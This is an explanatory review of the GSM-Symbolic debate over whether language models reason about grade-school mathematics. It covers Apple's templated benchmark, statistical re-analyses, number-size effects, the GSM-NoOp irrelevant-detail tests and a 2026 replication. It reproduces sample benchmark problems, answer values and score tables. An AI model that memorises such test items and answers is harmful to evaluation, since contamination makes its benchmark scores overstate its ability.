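# The GSM-Symbolic debate: do language models reason about mathematics or match patterns?

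## What did the Apple researchers test, and what did they report?

GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, for measuring how well language models solve grade-school mathematics problems. Five Apple researchers and an Apple intern from Washington State University released it in October 2024. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) reported that models which do well on a familiar set of problems lose accuracy when the numbers change or the problems get longer. They suggested that the models match patterns from their training text and do not really reason. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus endorsed that conclusion, but other researchers disputed it on grounds ranging from the statistics to the wording of the questions. A revised version of the paper (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

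A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing by adjusting its parameters (internal values, usually billions of them) until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model answers a question by producing one token after another. This procedure doesn't treat arithmetic differently from other text, so a correct answer to a word problem doesn't show how the model reached it.

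The usual test of that skill was GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced it. People wrote the problems, which take two to eight steps and need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In a typical one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 ÷ 16 = 6 each. Such problems were hard for the models of 2021. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results and estimated that a model trained on GSM8K in the ordinary way would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the test problems. Three years later, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 95% with far fewer parameters.

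Part of the improvement came from a change in how people posed the questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that placing a few worked examples before a question could get a large model to write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before its answer. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example before the question gave only an answer, but when the example spelled out the steps, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. With eight worked examples, accuracy on GSM8K more than doubled for the largest models they tried.

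A GSM8K score can also rise because of data contamination, which occurs when test questions and their solutions end up in the training data. GSM8K has been on the public web since 2021, and developers collect much of their training text from the web. A contaminated model may reproduce a solution from its training text, and its score then overstates how well it would do on unpublished problems. With a fixed list of questions, it is hard to tell whether a model reproduced a solution or worked it out. To address this, the Apple team kept the problems and changed their details.

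### Building a template

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 problems at random from the GSM8K test set and turned each into a template by replacing the names and numbers with variables and adding rules that keep the answer valid. In the problem they use as an illustration, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

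To make the template, the annotator first decides what may vary. Sophie becomes {name}, and the nephew becomes {family}, which can be a nephew, a cousin or a brother. The three toy counts become x, y and z, the total becomes {total}, and the number of balls becomes {ans}. Next come the ranges. In the printed template x, y and z each lie between 5 and 100, the total between 100 and 500, and the answer between 85 and 200. Last comes a condition that ties the numbers together:

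x + y + z + ans = total

Suppose the program draws the name Maya, the relative "cousin", and the counts 40, 25 and 12, which add up to 77. If the answer is 90, the total must be 167. That is within the total's permitted range, so the program accepts these values, and the solver must find how many balls bring Maya's toys to 167. The program would reject a total of 120, because the answer would then be 43, which is below the permitted minimum. The worked solution contains the same variables, so the program produces the correct answer along with the question. Other problems need other conditions. For example, a template for Beth's cookies would require the number of cookies to be divisible by the number of people, since grade-school answers should be whole numbers.

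The team then used software to confirm that none of the original values remained in the template text, that those values satisfied the conditions, and that they gave the original answer. A person also read ten random fillings of every template. After testing the models, the team again reviewed by hand any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. These checks do not guarantee that the ranges include the original values. In the Sophie template, the original numbers satisfy the equation, but the total of 62 and the answer of 14 both lie below the printed ranges, so every new version has larger numbers in those two places. Mirzadeh and colleagues aimed to keep the numbers close to the originals, but explained that they had to widen some ranges a little to get enough valid fillings.

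### The models and the test conditions

The researchers filled in each of the 100 templates 50 times, with different names and numbers, to make 5,000 problems. They arranged these into 50 sets of 100, with one problem from each template in every set. A model therefore takes essentially the same exam 50 times and gets 50 scores instead of one.

The Apple researchers tested 25 models. Of these, 21 were open models, which anyone can download, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They included Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi, Meta's Llama and models from the French company Mistral. The other four came from OpenAI. Two of them, o1-mini and o1-preview, were early reasoning models, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful outputs) to work through a long chain of thought before answering. All 25 date from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe an earlier generation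 of models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 re-run, took this as its starting point. *MathRobust-LV* (2025), which tested 34 models on reworded high-school problems, had already found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were comparatively stable, while smaller models lost 9 to 11%.

Every prompt began with an instruction to solve the problems step by step as an expert would, followed by eight GSM8K problems with worked solutions and then the target question. According to *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a later re-evaluation, a program scored each response by looking for a number after the words "The final answer is" and, if it found none, using the last number in the response.

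The researchers also had the models choose the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. Models often pick among likely tokens at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Greedy decoding removes that source of variation, so a difference between two of the 50 scores comes from the questions. OpenAI did not offer this setting for the o1 models, whose answers to an identical prompt did change, so part of the spread in their scores may come from random token selection.

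### New names and new numbers

Most models did worse on the new versions than on the 100 original questions. Google's Gemma2-9b fell from 87.0% to an average of 79.1%, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini from 88.0% to 82.1%. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. The researchers reported that for 21 of the 25 models, the original score was on the high side of the 50 new scores. They suggested contamination as one explanation, because a model that had seen the original questions in training would have an advantage only on those.

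Mirzadeh and colleagues also wrote that the performance of all models drops on GSM-Symbolic, but whether it does depends on the baseline. Their chart compares GSM-Symbolic with the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems, and every model plotted scores lower on GSM-Symbolic, by between 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.2 for an early Mistral model. When the baseline is the 100 problems that the templates came from, o1-mini rises from 93.0% to 94.5% on GSM-Symbolic, and Llama3-8b-instruct rises from 74.0% to 74.6%. Researchers disagree about whether the smaller differences are more than chance.

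The researchers also examined how much each model's accuracy varied between sets. Gemma2-9b's best and worst sets were more than 12 percentage points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15, although the same 100 solution methods work for every set. A single published GSM8K score doesn't show this variation.

To find out which changes did the damage, the team varied names and numbers separately. "Names" here covers people, places, foods and currencies.

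| Model | 100 originals | Names changed | Numbers changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |

All five of these models scored slightly higher on average when only the names changed. With new numbers, Gemma2-9b scored about four points lower and Phi-3.5-mini about three. Phi-3-medium lost nothing when only the numbers changed but 6.5 points when both names and numbers did, and Llama3-8b-instruct's scores were steady throughout. Even when only the names changed, scores varied between sets, with a standard deviation of one to two points. The researchers called this variation concerning because they would not expect it from a grade-school student who understood the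 mathematics.

### Longer problems

Among problems with no irrelevant information, changing the length had the largest effects. The team made three more versions of the benchmark. GSM-M1 has one fewer clause than GSM-Symbolic, GSM-P1 has one more, and GSM-P2 has two more. Their example problem is to calculate the price of a 60-minute phone call.

- GSM-M1: the call costs $0.60 a minute, so the price is 60 × 0.60 = $36.
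- GSM-Symbolic: after 10 minutes the rate drops to $0.50, so the price is 6 + 25 = $31.
- GSM-P1: after 25 minutes it drops again, to $0.30, so the price is 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24.
- GSM-P2: a bill over $10 also earns a 25% discount, which makes it $18.

| Model | GSM-M1 | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-P1 | GSM-P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
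| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-mini | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| o1-preview | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

Phi-3.5-mini lost almost half its accuracy between GSM-Symbolic and GSM-P2, and the standard deviation of its scores across the 50 sets rose from 3.4 to 6.3 points. By contrast, o1-preview stayed at 94.0%, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged in an appendix that its results were very strong at every level of difficulty.

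The researchers argued that accuracy falls faster with each added clause, while the number of steps grows roughly linearly. This counts against the simple explanation that a model makes errors at a constant rate per step, because each added clause should then remove about the same share of the remaining correct answers. Gemma2-9b kept 86% of its accuracy when the first clause was added, but only 61% of what remained when the second was added. However, the clauses may not be equally hard. A discount that applies only above a certain bill is a different sort of instruction from one more price band, and the researchers noted that adding a clause does not always add exactly one step.

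Arithmetic errors do not explain most of the fall either. The team extracted the equations that Gemma2-9b wrote in its solutions and found that 98.3% were correct on GSM-Symbolic and 97.1% on GSM-P2. If errors are independent, a solution with eight calculations, each with a 97.1% chance of being correct, would have no arithmetic errors about 79% of the time. That is well above the model's 41.8% accuracy on GSM-P2.

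Adding worked examples from GSM-P1 to the prompt did not improve scores on the harder GSM-P2. The researchers also trained Phi-3.5-mini further on 10,000 problems from separate GSM-P1 templates, and it improved slightly on GSM-P1 but got worse on GSM-P2. From this they concluded that more training data would not improve the reasoning of language models, though a test of one small model is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

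### From the scores to a claim about reasoning

In the conference version, Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as the process by which an agent, human or machine, uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. Novelty separates reasoning from remembering a solution or imitating familiar steps. They use "pattern matching" to mean solving a problem by aligning it with similar problems and solution steps from the training data. This differs from plain memorization because a model may match fairly abstract steps and so solve many new problems, while still falling short of what they call formal reasoning.

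Matching problems to similar training examples would explain much of what the researchers found. Changing the numbers in a problem can alter which examples it resembles, so scores vary from set to set. Longer problems have fewer close matches in the training data, so accuracy drops and the spread widens. Contamination cannot explain these effects of length, because the GSM-P1 and GSM-P2 problems were all new. The researchers saw further support in GSM-NoOp, a version that adds an irrelevant detail to each problem, where accuracy fell by up to 65 points. They hypothesize that the models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and try to replicate steps from their training data.

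The inference needs a premise about what real reasoning would look like, and the original paper left it mostly unstated. Mirzadeh and colleagues spelled it out in an appendix that they added later, in reply to criticism. Let o be an original GSM8K question and x the same question with new names. For a "true reasoner", they say:

P(x correct | o correct) = 1 and P(x correct | o wrong) = 0

The premise is that a person solves either every renamed version of a problem or none, depending on whether they understand it. Their analogy is a student who has mastered grade-school mathematics but knows no high-school mathematics. On a test with ten questions of each kind, this student gets ten right whichever questions the examiner picks. On this view, a score that varies when only the names change is a sign that something other than understanding produced it. Extending the premise to new numbers also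 requires assuming that the calculations stay easy. Extending it to added clauses requires assuming more than that, because a longer problem is a different problem.

The researchers acknowledge that the ideal is extreme, since people overlook things and make arithmetic mistakes. They expect such errors to be very rare on questions this simple, especially for someone with scratch paper, but they did not test any people.

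## Is the drop from changed names and numbers real?

Most of the 25 models scored a few points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the 100 original questions. But a test of only 100 questions gives an imprecise score. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that chance could account for most of the individual gaps. They also argued that the new questions contain larger numbers, which would make them harder whether or not a model reasons.

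### How much variation does chance produce?

Ivanova and colleagues treat each question as the toss of a weighted coin. A model has a fixed probability p of answering correctly, and its success on one question has no bearing on the next. The number of correct answers to N questions then follows a binomial distribution, whose standard deviation is

√(N × p × (1 − p))

Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on GSM-Symbolic. With p = 0.821 and N = 100, the formula gives a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.821 × 0.179), or about 3.8 points. The standard deviation across Apple's 50 sets was 3.4 points, so the model's scores varied slightly less than chance alone would produce. GPT-4o (2.2 points expected, 1.9 observed) and Gemma2-9b (4.1 expected, 3.0 observed) also varied less than expected. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the observed spread is smaller because templates differ in difficulty. If a model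 always solves one template and always fails another, neither adds any variation.

The formula also predicts a wider spread on longer problems, because accuracy falls on them and p × (1 − p) is largest when p is one half. Ivanova and colleagues call the growing spread a trivial consequence of falling accuracy, and reject the claim that it shows pattern matching becoming harder. Falling accuracy explains why the spread grows, but may not explain the full increase. For Phi-3.5-mini on GSM-P2, the formula gives 5.0 points and Apple observed 6.3. Either errors tended to cluster in the same sets, or the GSM-P2 sets had fewer than 100 questions.

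### Is the average drop statistically significant?

For each of 25 models, Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to compare the success rate on the 100 original questions with the rate on GSM-Symbolic. A difference is usually called statistically significant if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance alone, is below 5%. Three models did significantly worse on GSM-Symbolic (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2), Llama3-8b did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference.

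Two of those four results probably come from a mistake in Apple's table. Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b are base models, and each has an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. Mirzadeh and colleagues report identical GSM-Symbolic averages and standard deviations for five such pairs, which is very unlikely for different models. Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b score differently from their instruction-tuned versions on the original questions, so the test may be comparing one model's original score with another model's GSM-Symbolic score.

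Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez re-ran 20 of the models in 2026 for *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, and their scores support this suspicion. Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the new versions, but in Apple's table it fell from 50.0% to 25.6%. Llama3-8b fell from 55.0% to 47.4%, but in Apple's table it rose from 61.0% to 74.6%. Without these two models, Fisher's test shows two significant declines and no significant improvements.

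A decline too small to detect in any one model can still show up across several. Ivanova and colleagues tested for this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the models' changes by size and checks whether the declines outweigh the improvements. Because related models tend to make similar errors, they used one instruction-tuned model from each family. The p-value was 0.047 for seven large models and 0.078 for seven small ones. The doubtful entries for the base models should not affect these figures. Ivanova and colleagues describe the result as weak evidence of a decline, though the lowest p-value possible with seven models is about 0.016, even if all seven get worse. All the models also answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have easy numbers, every model would do better on them, and the test would show a decline on the changed versions.

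Mirzadeh and colleagues reached a different verdict with a one-sample t-test. This test compares the average of the 50 GSM-Symbolic scores with the original score, which it treats as an exact value. They reported significant differences for the overwhelming majority of models, with Llama3-8b and GPT-4o as exceptions. For Phi-3.5-mini, which scored 88.0% on the originals, the treatment of that one score decides the outcome:

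| Treatment of the 88.0% | Standard error (points) | Size of the 5.9-point gap | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact value | 0.5 | 12 standard errors | below 0.001 |
| One more set like the other 50 | 3.4 | 1.7 standard errors | 0.09 |
| The result of 100 coin tosses | 3.9 | 1.5 standard errors | 0.13 |

The t-test shows that Phi-3.5-mini's average on the new versions is below 88.0%. But the contamination argument depends on whether the original numbers are easier for the model than other numbers that could have appeared in the same problems, and the originals supply only one set of numbers per problem. The second row of the table fits that question better than the first. By the t-test, o1-mini's rise from 93.0% to 94.5% is also significant, which neither contamination nor pattern matching would predict.

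The coin-toss comparison easily misses real effects. If Phi-3.5-mini's true drop were 5.9 points, a test with 100 original questions would reach significance only about a third of the time. The 21 non-significant results therefore do not show that those models' accuracy held steady.

### Do larger numbers explain the drop?

Apple's ranges for the Sophie template exclude two of the original values, so the program can never produce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues proposed narrower ranges that include all of them. For example, they would allow 4 to 40 bouncy balls in the tube, which they also considered more realistic than Apple's 85 to 200.

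To estimate how much the larger numbers matter, they gave Phi-3.5-mini and Llama3-8b-instruct about 3,000 plain addition problems, such as 147 + 562. They fitted a formula that predicts success from the number of digits and the number of carries. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra digit cut the odds of a correct sum by about 23%. The Sophie problem takes three additions or subtractions. With Apple's ranges, the formula gives Phi-3.5-mini success rates of 94.9%, 94.1% and 92.0% on the three steps, which multiply to an 82.1% chance of getting all three right. With the narrower ranges, that chance is 86.6%. The larger numbers could therefore lower the model's score on this template by 4.5 points through arithmetic errors alone, not far from its 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated drop from arithmetic errors is only 0.8 points.

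The figure for Phi-3.5-mini is probably too high. Even with the narrower ranges and perfect reasoning, the formula gives at most 86.6% on a three-step addition problem. The model actually scored 88.0% on the originals, which take two to eight steps and include multiplication and division. It presumably adds more reliably when it writes out a solution than when it answers a bare sum. The estimate also covers only one template, and other templates may have ranges closer to the original numbers.

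Mirzadeh and colleagues responded that, in their tests, Gemma2-9b and Phi-3-medium were nearly perfect at bare addition and subtraction with results of up to four digits. They also checked the equations Gemma2-9b wrote in its answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic.

That small difference adds up over several steps. If errors are independent, a solution with four calculations has a 95.7% chance of having no arithmetic errors at the GSM8K rate and a 93.4% chance at the GSM-Symbolic rate, a gap of 2.3 points. With eight calculations, the gap is 4.3 points. Gemma2-9b's score fell by 7.9 points, so arithmetic errors probably explain some of its drop, but less than half. The check also misses some errors. If a model misreads 31 blocks as 13 and writes 13 + 8 = 21, the equation counts as correct. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not run the check on Phi-3.5-mini,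 for which Ivanova and colleagues had estimated the larger effect.

### Should a true reasoner's score vary at all?

In their later appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues reject the coin-toss model. They assume that a true reasoner solves either every renamed version of a question or none, so the expected standard deviation is zero and any variation counts against the language model. They acknowledge that statistical significance depends on assumptions about the data, and that they should have stated their own more clearly. They leave readers to decide which assumptions are better.

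They make this argument only about new names, because renaming leaves the arithmetic unchanged. That rules out larger numbers as an explanation, but not calculation errors. Even a change as small as a new name can cause the model to make an error in a calculation it previously got right.

The observed variation falls between what the two theories predict. Gemma2-9b averaged 88.6% when only the names changed, for which the coin-toss model predicts a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Across the models, Apple observed standard deviations of one to two points. A standard deviation of 1.5 points could arise if a model had a 50% chance on nine templates and always solved or always failed each of the other 91, or if it had a 5% chance of error on 47 templates and never varied on the rest. Total scores cannot distinguish these cases, though the first would suggest that the model only partly understands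 the nine templates, and the second would look more like carelessness.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that Gemma2-9b sometimes failed renamed versions of questions it had solved. This shows that the model is inconsistent, but finding out why would require reading the failed solutions. In the 2026 re-run, which changed both names and numbers, Phi-3.5-mini got all 51 versions right or all 51 wrong on only 33% of templates, and the larger Gemma2-27b did so on 56%. Even rare slips produce a lot of inconsistency over many attempts. A solver with perfect understanding and a 1% chance of a slip on each problem would get all 51 versions right on only about 60% of templates.

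Giving consistent answers when the names change would not prove that a model reasons either. A program that had memorized the solution to Sophie's problem and ignored the names would also pass the renaming test.

### Allowing for the difficulty of each template

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez dropped the assumption that every question is equally hard. For each model they fitted a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method for data in which some observations belong together, as the versions of one template do. In simplified form, it is

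log-odds of a correct answer = a + u + b × v

Here a is the model's general level, u is an adjustment for how easy that template is for the model, v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and b measures the effect of the new names and numbers. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* handles the same issue by resampling whole templates, so that ten versions of one problem do not count as ten independent questions.

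Eight of the 20 models showed a significant effect, and all eight got worse. One of them, Phi-3.5-mini, fell from 87.0% to 79.4% (p = 0.013), so a drop much like the one that Fisher's test had found non-significant was significant under the more realistic model. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and scores fell by 5.3 points on average. However, twenty tests will produce about one false alarm on average. After a standard correction for this, only Phi-2's fall from 60.0% to 39.7% remained significant.

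The re-evaluation also confirmed that the numbers had shifted upwards. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12, so at some cut-off the share of numbers below it was 12 percentage points lower in the new questions than in the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, but they counted digits in the answers, while Długosz and colleagues looked at whole numbers in the question text.

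When Długosz and colleagues added number size to the equation, four of the eight effects stopped being significant, but number size didn't necessarily explain all of each effect. Phi-3.5-mini's odds of answering a new version correctly were 0.33 times its odds on the original before the adjustment and 0.59 times after it. For Gemma-2b, the ratio rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, so most of its estimated drop remained, but the estimate was too uncertain to be significant.

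The researchers then tested the eight affected models with four more prompt formats, making five in all. Two of the new formats kept the worked examples in words but presented them differently, and one of these also listed the given values and the quantity to find. The other two asked for a Python function, so that a computer would do the arithmetic.

| Prompt format | Models with a significant drop |
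|---|---|
| Original | 8 |
| Simple wording | 2 (Phi-2, Gemma-2b) |
| Structured wording | 1 (Phi-2) |
| Simple code | 1 (Phi-3.5-mini) |
| Structured code | 0 |

Phi-2's results suggest that it had trouble with arithmetic. Its large drop persisted with both reworded prompts, but when it wrote simple code, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions. Llama3-8b no longer showed a significant drop with the simple wording, but this isn't evidence of sound reasoning, because its score on the originals fell from 55% to 21%, partly because it often returned an empty answer.

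Długosz and colleagues concluded that only two models, the base version of Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7b, seemed to rely purely on learnt patterns. Both did significantly worse on the changed questions only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not explain the drop. The team reached this conclusion by elimination and called it a hypothesis that could be tested by examining the models' internal workings. They also acknowledged that a drop disappearing with every new prompt could reflect extreme sensitivity to formatting.

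Their scores differed from Apple's by up to 22 points on the original questions, possibly because Apple did not specify the exact model versions. They tested only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so their results do not cover GPT-4o or the o1 models. They also left out GSM-NoOp, the version that adds irrelevant details, on which Ivanova and colleagues had found a significant drop for every model.

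## Does being misled by an irrelevant detail show a lack of reasoning?

The largest drops in accuracy in Apple's study came from GSM-NoOp. Mirzadeh and colleagues made it by adding a statement to GSM-Symbolic problems that looks relevant but should not change the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? Small kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8b worked out 88 for Sunday, but then subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

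| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-9b | 79.1 | 22.3 | 56.8 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

The widely quoted figure of 65 points matches Phi-3-mini's drop from 83.7%, its score on the full GSM8K test set. Ivanova and colleagues found the drops significant for every model, so chance cannot explain falls of this size. Extra length doesn't explain them either, at least for the strongest models, since GPT-4o and o1-preview both scored much higher on problems with two extra relevant clauses (GSM-P2) than on problems with one irrelevant clause.

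Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that irrelevant details mislead models because the models turn statements into operations without understanding them. For example, they often saw models treat "discount" as multiplication regardless of the context. Most training problems contain only the information needed to solve them, so a model that imitates their solutions would learn to use every number.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already shown the basic effect in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They added unnecessary sentences to GSM8K problems and found that even one could substantially lower accuracy, including on problems the models otherwise solved. They also found that worked examples containing irrelevant information made models more robust. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that the difficulty is more fundamental, because worked examples did not help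 in their own tests.

### Solved examples in the prompt

In one follow-up test, the Apple team replaced the eight solved problems in the usual prompt with eight solved versions of the target question, with different numbers and no irrelevant detail. For the kiwi problem, each example would show that the solution is to double Friday's number and add up the three days. The main models tested did not improve by more than the usual variation between sets. Some models that scored lower on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic did much better.

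This result is hard to explain as pattern matching, because each model was given eight near-identical solutions and only needed to copy the steps. Ivanova and colleagues suggested that the failure might show that the models struggle to match patterns in the prompt. If so, the weaker models may have succeeded by copying rather than by reasoning better. The eight examples also don't show what to do with the new detail, and a solver could reasonably suspect that the one thing that has changed is there for a purpose.

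The other follow-up test gave the models eight solved examples, each a different GSM-NoOp question with an irrelevant detail that the solution ignored. Llama3-8b's accuracy stayed the same and Phi-3's fell slightly. If these models had used irrelevant details only because details in math questions usually matter, the examples should have helped. Both models are small, however, and GPT-4o or o1-preview might have responded differently.

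### Is it reasonable to assume that a detail matters?

The blog post *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024) raised an objection to GSM-NoOp within days of the paper's appearance. Its title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners interpret a remark by assuming the speaker is being cooperative and relevant. If a friend mentions that five kiwis were small, the listener may infer that the size matters, perhaps because only kiwis above a certain size count. People learn in school to drop this assumption for word problems, which can contain traps. On this view, a model that subtracts the five kiwis has understood the conventions of conversation but applied them in the wrong setting.

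The blogger told ChatGPT that the kiwi problem came from an intelligence test and might contain irrelevant information meant to mislead. ChatGPT then called the remark about size irrelevant and answered 190. This shows the model could solve the problem, but it is one conversation, and the warning nearly gave away the trick.

An earlier and larger experiment suggests the opposite. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) found that telling Llama-2-70B-chat to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve its accuracy on Shi and colleagues' problems. Having the model first extract the relevant parts of the problem, then solve it from those, raised accuracy by about 12% when the added sentences were off-topic and 10% when they were on-topic. If the model had simply been mistaken about the questioner's intentions, the instruction should have corrected it. The result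 fits better with a model that has trouble ignoring text in its prompt, though Llama-2 is much weaker than the models at the top of Apple's table.

There is some independent evidence that models respond to how people present mathematics as well as to its logical content. In *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write word problems from equations and then recover the equations from the problems. It recovered the original order 52% of the time and the reversed order 0.2% of the time, so the word problems preserved the order even though it made no mathematical difference. The researchers suggest that some apparent brittleness, including sensitivity to logically extraneous information, may come from models responding to how people communicate mathematics. They did not test whether this explains errors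 like the kiwi subtraction.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on the wording of each question, and the three examples that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed differ a good deal.

- **Kiwis.** The literal answer is clearly 190, but the "but" before the remark about size hints at an exception. The reading that gives 185 is strained, though possible. In its response, o1-mini simply asserted that it needed to subtract the small kiwis, without giving a reason.
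- **Donated bread.** A café sells sourdough loaves at $9 and muffins at $3. Someone buys ten of each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. Giving bread away does not change what it cost, so the answer is 90 − 30 = $60. Both o1 models compared only the items kept and answered 63 − 24 = $39. The question makes the donation a condition, which invites the solver to use it, and one of the responses explained that it was calculating the cost of what the buyer keeps.
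- **Inflation.** At today's prices, an eraser is $6.75, a notebook $11 and a ream of paper $19. Liam buys 24 erasers, 10 notebooks and one ream. How much should he pay now, assuming that prices were 10% cheaper last year? The answer is 162 + 110 + 19 = $291. But o1-preview reduced every price by 10% and answered $261.90.

The conversational objection fails for the inflation question. The listed prices are current, and Liam is paying now. No sensible reading lowers the prices, since even a solver who thought the inflation rate must matter and mistook them for last year's would have to raise them, for a total of about $323. The response from o1-preview explicitly calculated last year's prices, then gave their total as what Liam should pay today.

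### A replication with filtered details

Apple published only three GSM-NoOp questions, too few to show how many are ambiguous. In March 2026, another team built a substitute. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a detail meant to be irrelevant for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, using the three published examples as a guide, and 945 of the results were usable. GPT-5.5 then classified the details as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It classified only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) as irrelevant.

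The team tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple's paper came out, giving them eight worked GSM8K examples as in the original study. On the unfiltered questions, accuracy dropped about as much as it had in Apple's study. On the 117 questions that passed the filter, accuracy was 0 to 2 points lower than without the added detail, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The team concluded that the models had reasonably judged that the added information might matter.

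GPT-4o was a 2024 model, so newer training cannot explain its recovery. The result also contradicts the idea that GPT-4o turns any irrelevant number into an operation. With only 117 questions and accuracy around 95%, the margin of error is roughly 4 points in either direction, so the test could have missed a small effect but not a 30-point drop.

This finding is less certain to hold for Apple's own questions. The team inferred that the two sets were alike because accuracy dropped by a similar amount on both before filtering, but similar drops can have different causes. In one detail the team rejected, three of a player's baskets turned out to be two-pointers instead of three-pointers. A solver who adjusts the score for that is probably right, which would make the answer key wrong. Apple's set may have contained fewer such mistakes and more details that really were irrelevant.

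The filter is a bigger problem. GPT-5.5 is itself a language model, and if it tends to find the same details relevant as the models being tested, it will remove exactly the questions that mislead them. The surviving questions would then be easy by construction. Some of the printed examples support this worry:

| Detail | GPT-5.5's decision |
|---|---|
| A 15% discount applies to purchases of 50 or more anchors (the order is smaller) | Kept |
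| Four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls | Kept |
| Last month the items were on sale for €12 each | Rejected as ambiguous |
| Last season the same bags contained 8 kg each | Rejected as ambiguous |

The first detail has a condition that plainly rules it out, and the second suggests no calculation. The two rejected details are about the past, and a careful reader would normally ignore them in a question about the present. They resemble the detail in the inflation question, the best of Apple's three printed examples.

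Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the details and would have kept 36% of them. Cohen's kappa between the two models was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drop was still indistinguishable from zero with Opus's larger selection, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's stricter one. But both judges are language models and may make the same mistakes. Having people judge the details and solve the questions would separate unfair questions from ones that mislead only machines.

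### How do people handle irrelevant numbers?

According to the Los Angeles Times' *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can’t think* (2024), the average grade-school child gets the kiwi problem right. Apple's study cannot confirm this, but psychologists have studied similar problems.

Studies of whether irrelevant numbers mislead students have mixed findings. In *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, Hickendorff (2021) gave 444 Dutch pupils in grades three to six 48 arithmetic problems, some with an irrelevant number in the story. One problem, for example, mentions that the 684 contestants in a cycling race come from 10 countries before saying that 248 drop out. Within each grade, pupils did as well on these problems as on the same kind without the extra number. By contrast, *Word problems*, a review of what makes such questions hard, describes research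 in which extra information lowered students' accuracy because they believed they should use every number.

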